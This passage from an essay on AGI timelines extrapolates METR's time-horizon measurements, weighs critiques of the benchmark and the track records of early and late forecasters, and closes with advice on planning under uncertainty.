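- h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.
- β measures how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

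A working month is about 167 hours. That is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, and 16 has to double about 3.4 times to reach it. The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

- METR's table of January 2026 gives 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, 3.4 doublings take about 10 months, and a model reaches a month-long horizon in early 2027.
- Later estimates give about 4 months, which makes it 14 months, or the spring of 2027.
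- The trend from 2019 to 2025 was about 7 months, which makes it 24 months, or the spring of 2028.

### What the sum leaves out

A 50% success rate is low for most work. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart doesn't show success at 95% or 99%. METR does publish horizons for 80% success, which for Mythos Preview is about 4 hours. Its 50% and 80% horizons both fit the formula with β set to 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, Mythos would reach 95% only on tasks of up to about 50 minutes and 99% only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes.

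The tasks are also tidier than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. For example, a program scores every answer, no other people or agents are involved, and few tasks punish a single mistake. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative sample of METR's peers, so the horizons are too long if those people were slow.

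In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure already includes his upward adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark data to the newest models would give a figure 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

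Some of this gap may come from how people measure a task. A specialist working on familiar code can be up to ten times as fast as the capable outsiders whom METR timed, so 16 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time might count as more than two hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a threefold difference. Here is the same sum from three starting points, with the time until a month-long horizon:

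| Starting figure | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 4 hours at 80% success, METR's tasks | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, OpenAI's own work | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |

If AI improves at the same rate on METR's tasks and on real work, it will therefore reach the milestone a year or two later on real work. Naam thinks the rates differ, and estimates that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. A few months of data from one company can't settle this, but it is the most important question about the method, because the gap would widen every year if real work improved at half the speed of the benchmark.

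Other errors could bring the date closer. METR's tests contained few tasks long enough for Mythos to fail, so the 16-hour estimate is only a lower bound. If the true figure was 32 hours, the calculation needs one fewer doubling. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR placed somewhere between 5 and 66 hours. At four months per doubling, reaching a month-long horizon would take about 20 months from the low end of that range and 5 months from the high end.

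METR has since tried to improve the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new evidence on 20 November and found that abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although METR had to estimate how long people would take on them. The models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

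Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

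This makes recent progress look more impressive. Models took 21 months to get through most of the easy stretch, from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40. They then covered the harder stretch from 40 minutes to 12 hours, an eighteenfold increase, in 14 months. Even allowing for the noise in the latest figure, progress seems to have sped up as the tasks got harder.

The largest gap in the calculation is between a month-long horizon and AGI. Second Thoughts says that METR's original study reveals little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. In August, Lifland and colleagues said they didn't know what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be. Requiring a horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) instead of a month means another 3.6 doublings, which adds 10 to 25 months. METR's data doesn't show which standard is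 right.

### Reasons to doubt the early dates

Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1965 failed, and most bold predictions since then have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent. By September it had settled five, and only one, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, had come true. The failures included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Musk's that it would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025.

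Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If each of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop counts as a failure, the rule gives AGI about a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten years. But the rule uses no information about AI except that AGI hasn't been achieved yet.

The failed forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will be wrong, and forecasts of 2050 can't yet be checked. This would be true even if AGI were going to arrive next year. Simon also had no measured trend to extend and no system that could attempt most office work. His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it gives us little reason to expect AGI at any particular later date.

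Forecasts also deserve doubt because many forecasters gain from early dates. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May he was suggesting around 2030, and by August he was suggesting 2028 or 2029. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He may be sincere, but it is hard to tell how much of his urgency is meant to persuade.

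The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and early predicted dates for AGI help its case. METR is more independent. It takes no money from AI companies, though The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that it gets free computing credits from them.

But forecasters with a stake in AI have recently done well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months generally took between six and eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger would count many of those forecasts as failures because they missed their dates. Still, someone who planned for the leaders' predictions to come true a year late would have done better than someone who ignored them. Todd also has a stake in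 the question, since he founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of AI, but most of his comparisons use public results.

Forecasters can also defend a failed forecast by changing the definition of AGI. If models still can't do a routine office job in 2028, somebody will point to a weaker definition that they meet, as Brockman could with Astra. A bet with written tasks and agreed judges, like the one between Marcus and Brundage, prevents this. The AI Futures Project's milestones are precise but hard to observe, because they depend on what a company would choose in a situation it may never face.

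The project's dates have also moved. *AI 2027* centred on 2027 when it came out in April 2025. In December 2025 the project published a new model that took more account of shortages of electricity, chips and data centres. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the model's central date for automating programming was May 2031, with superintelligence in July 2034. Less than a year later, the forecast was back to 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but swings this large suggest that the uncertainty at any moment is much wider than the latest date implies.

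In a survey, you can ask researchers for the year by which AGI has an even chance of existing, or you can name a year and ask how likely AGI is by then. The answers should agree, but Sarma and colleagues say that differences in framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

This makes the date from any single survey unreliable, but it affects the trend less, because AI Impacts asked the same questions in successive surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

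Finally, continuing these trends would take enormous resources. Aschenbrenner thought that AGI would require spending of about a trillion dollars a year and at least 20% of the electricity the United States then produced. In March 2025 The New Atlantis compared that spending with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI, and said that the country was not on course to reach a trillion. The supply of good text for training models is also running short.

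Money has been less of a limit than that comparison suggested. Alphabet alone expects its 2026 spending to be about twice Stargate's yearly figure. Developers have also got around part of the shortage of text by training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Electricity is a harder limit, because building a power station takes longer than raising money. Growth like this has to slow eventually, but that could happen before or after AI reaches AGI.

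### The same test for late dates

People who gave late dates have a poor recent record too. Todd reports the following results, and his own forecasts in the table were higher than most:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
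| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026, on OpenAI's account |

The most embarrassing error is in the last row, where the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, was wrong by about 28 years. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed OpenAI's result, but the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only two months later, though a mathematician directed that work. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters, who are known for their calibration, underestimated progress more than the experts did. The Forecasting Research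 Institute accepts that its median expert is probably underestimating progress on benchmarks by a lot.

These errors are a good reason to move the late dates earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. Most of the table covers tasks whose answers a program can check, which is where AI improves fastest. Most forecasters also expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd says they were right. The errors count less against someone who thinks AGI is far off because ordinary work is messy than against someone who thought AI couldn't do original mathematics.

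Some forecasts have moved later. On Metaculus, the median for weakly general AI was roughly 2027 during 2025, but by July 2026 it was August 2028. This is odd because AI beat most expectations that year. The question's tests may partly explain the change. A single system has to pass all of them, including a 1980s Atari game and a typed conversation in the style of a contest that is no longer held. The date could move later simply because no laboratory runs the tests.

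Late forecasts also have an unfair advantage because nobody can refute them for decades. You can judge them sooner only by what else the forecaster expects, so anyone who predicts AGI in 2050 should be willing to say what AI will still be unable to do in 2030.

### Hogarth's range

In April 2023 Hogarth wrote that estimates for when AGI would arrive ranged from a decade to half a century or more, so the earliest date was about 2033. He contrasted this with the view of a researcher at a dinner, who thought AGI could come at any time.

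AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so neither view has been proven wrong. The researcher said only that it was possible, and three and a half years without it are weak evidence against him. But opinion has moved a long way towards his view. Legg, Hassabis and the AI Futures Project all now put their milestones before the start of Hogarth's range, and Metaculus's stricter date falls just before it. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is still well within that range.

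The evidence has changed since Hogarth wrote. GPT-4 was then a month old and had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Three years later, Mythos Preview had one at least 240 times as long, which is nearly eight doublings at about four and a half months each. Under the older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, it would have reached about two and a half hours.

### Planning without a date

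People who can't choose between these forecasts still have to make decisions, and it would be equally unreasonable for them to rule out AGI by 2028 or to count on it. Some of the people predicting it by then were recently right about much else, but the best models fail at routine judgement, and the forecast dates shift by as much as four years within a single year.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. He says a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it has no fallback for when things take longer. By this standard, it would be a bad plan for a government to wait until 2030 to start thinking about AGI, or for a laboratory to spend everything on the assumption that AGI will arrive in 2027.

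Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. The same approach to AGI would give priority to measures that are cheap but slow to set up. If a government needs three years to hire inspectors who understand AI, and waits for proof that AGI is close, it may not have them until after AGI arrives. Better protection against the theft of models is worth having whenever AGI comes. Retraining half the workforce would be expensive and might prepare people for the wrong jobs, so it makes sense to wait for changes in employment and productivity.

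The same goes for individuals. A 20-year-old should probably finish a nursing or engineering degree, since the degree will be useful if AGI comes late and the student loses little if AGI comes early. Borrowing heavily on the assumption that AGI will soon make everyone rich would be foolish.

The early dates also depend on what people do. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and it published its forecast partly to persuade people to slow it. If laboratories or governments did so, AGI could arrive later than 2027 without the forecast having been wrong.

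Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. They suggest abandoning the assumptions behind long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that Claude leads is the nearest public measure of research automation, but the company rated itself. A government that wants to rely on such evidence will need the right to check the numbers.
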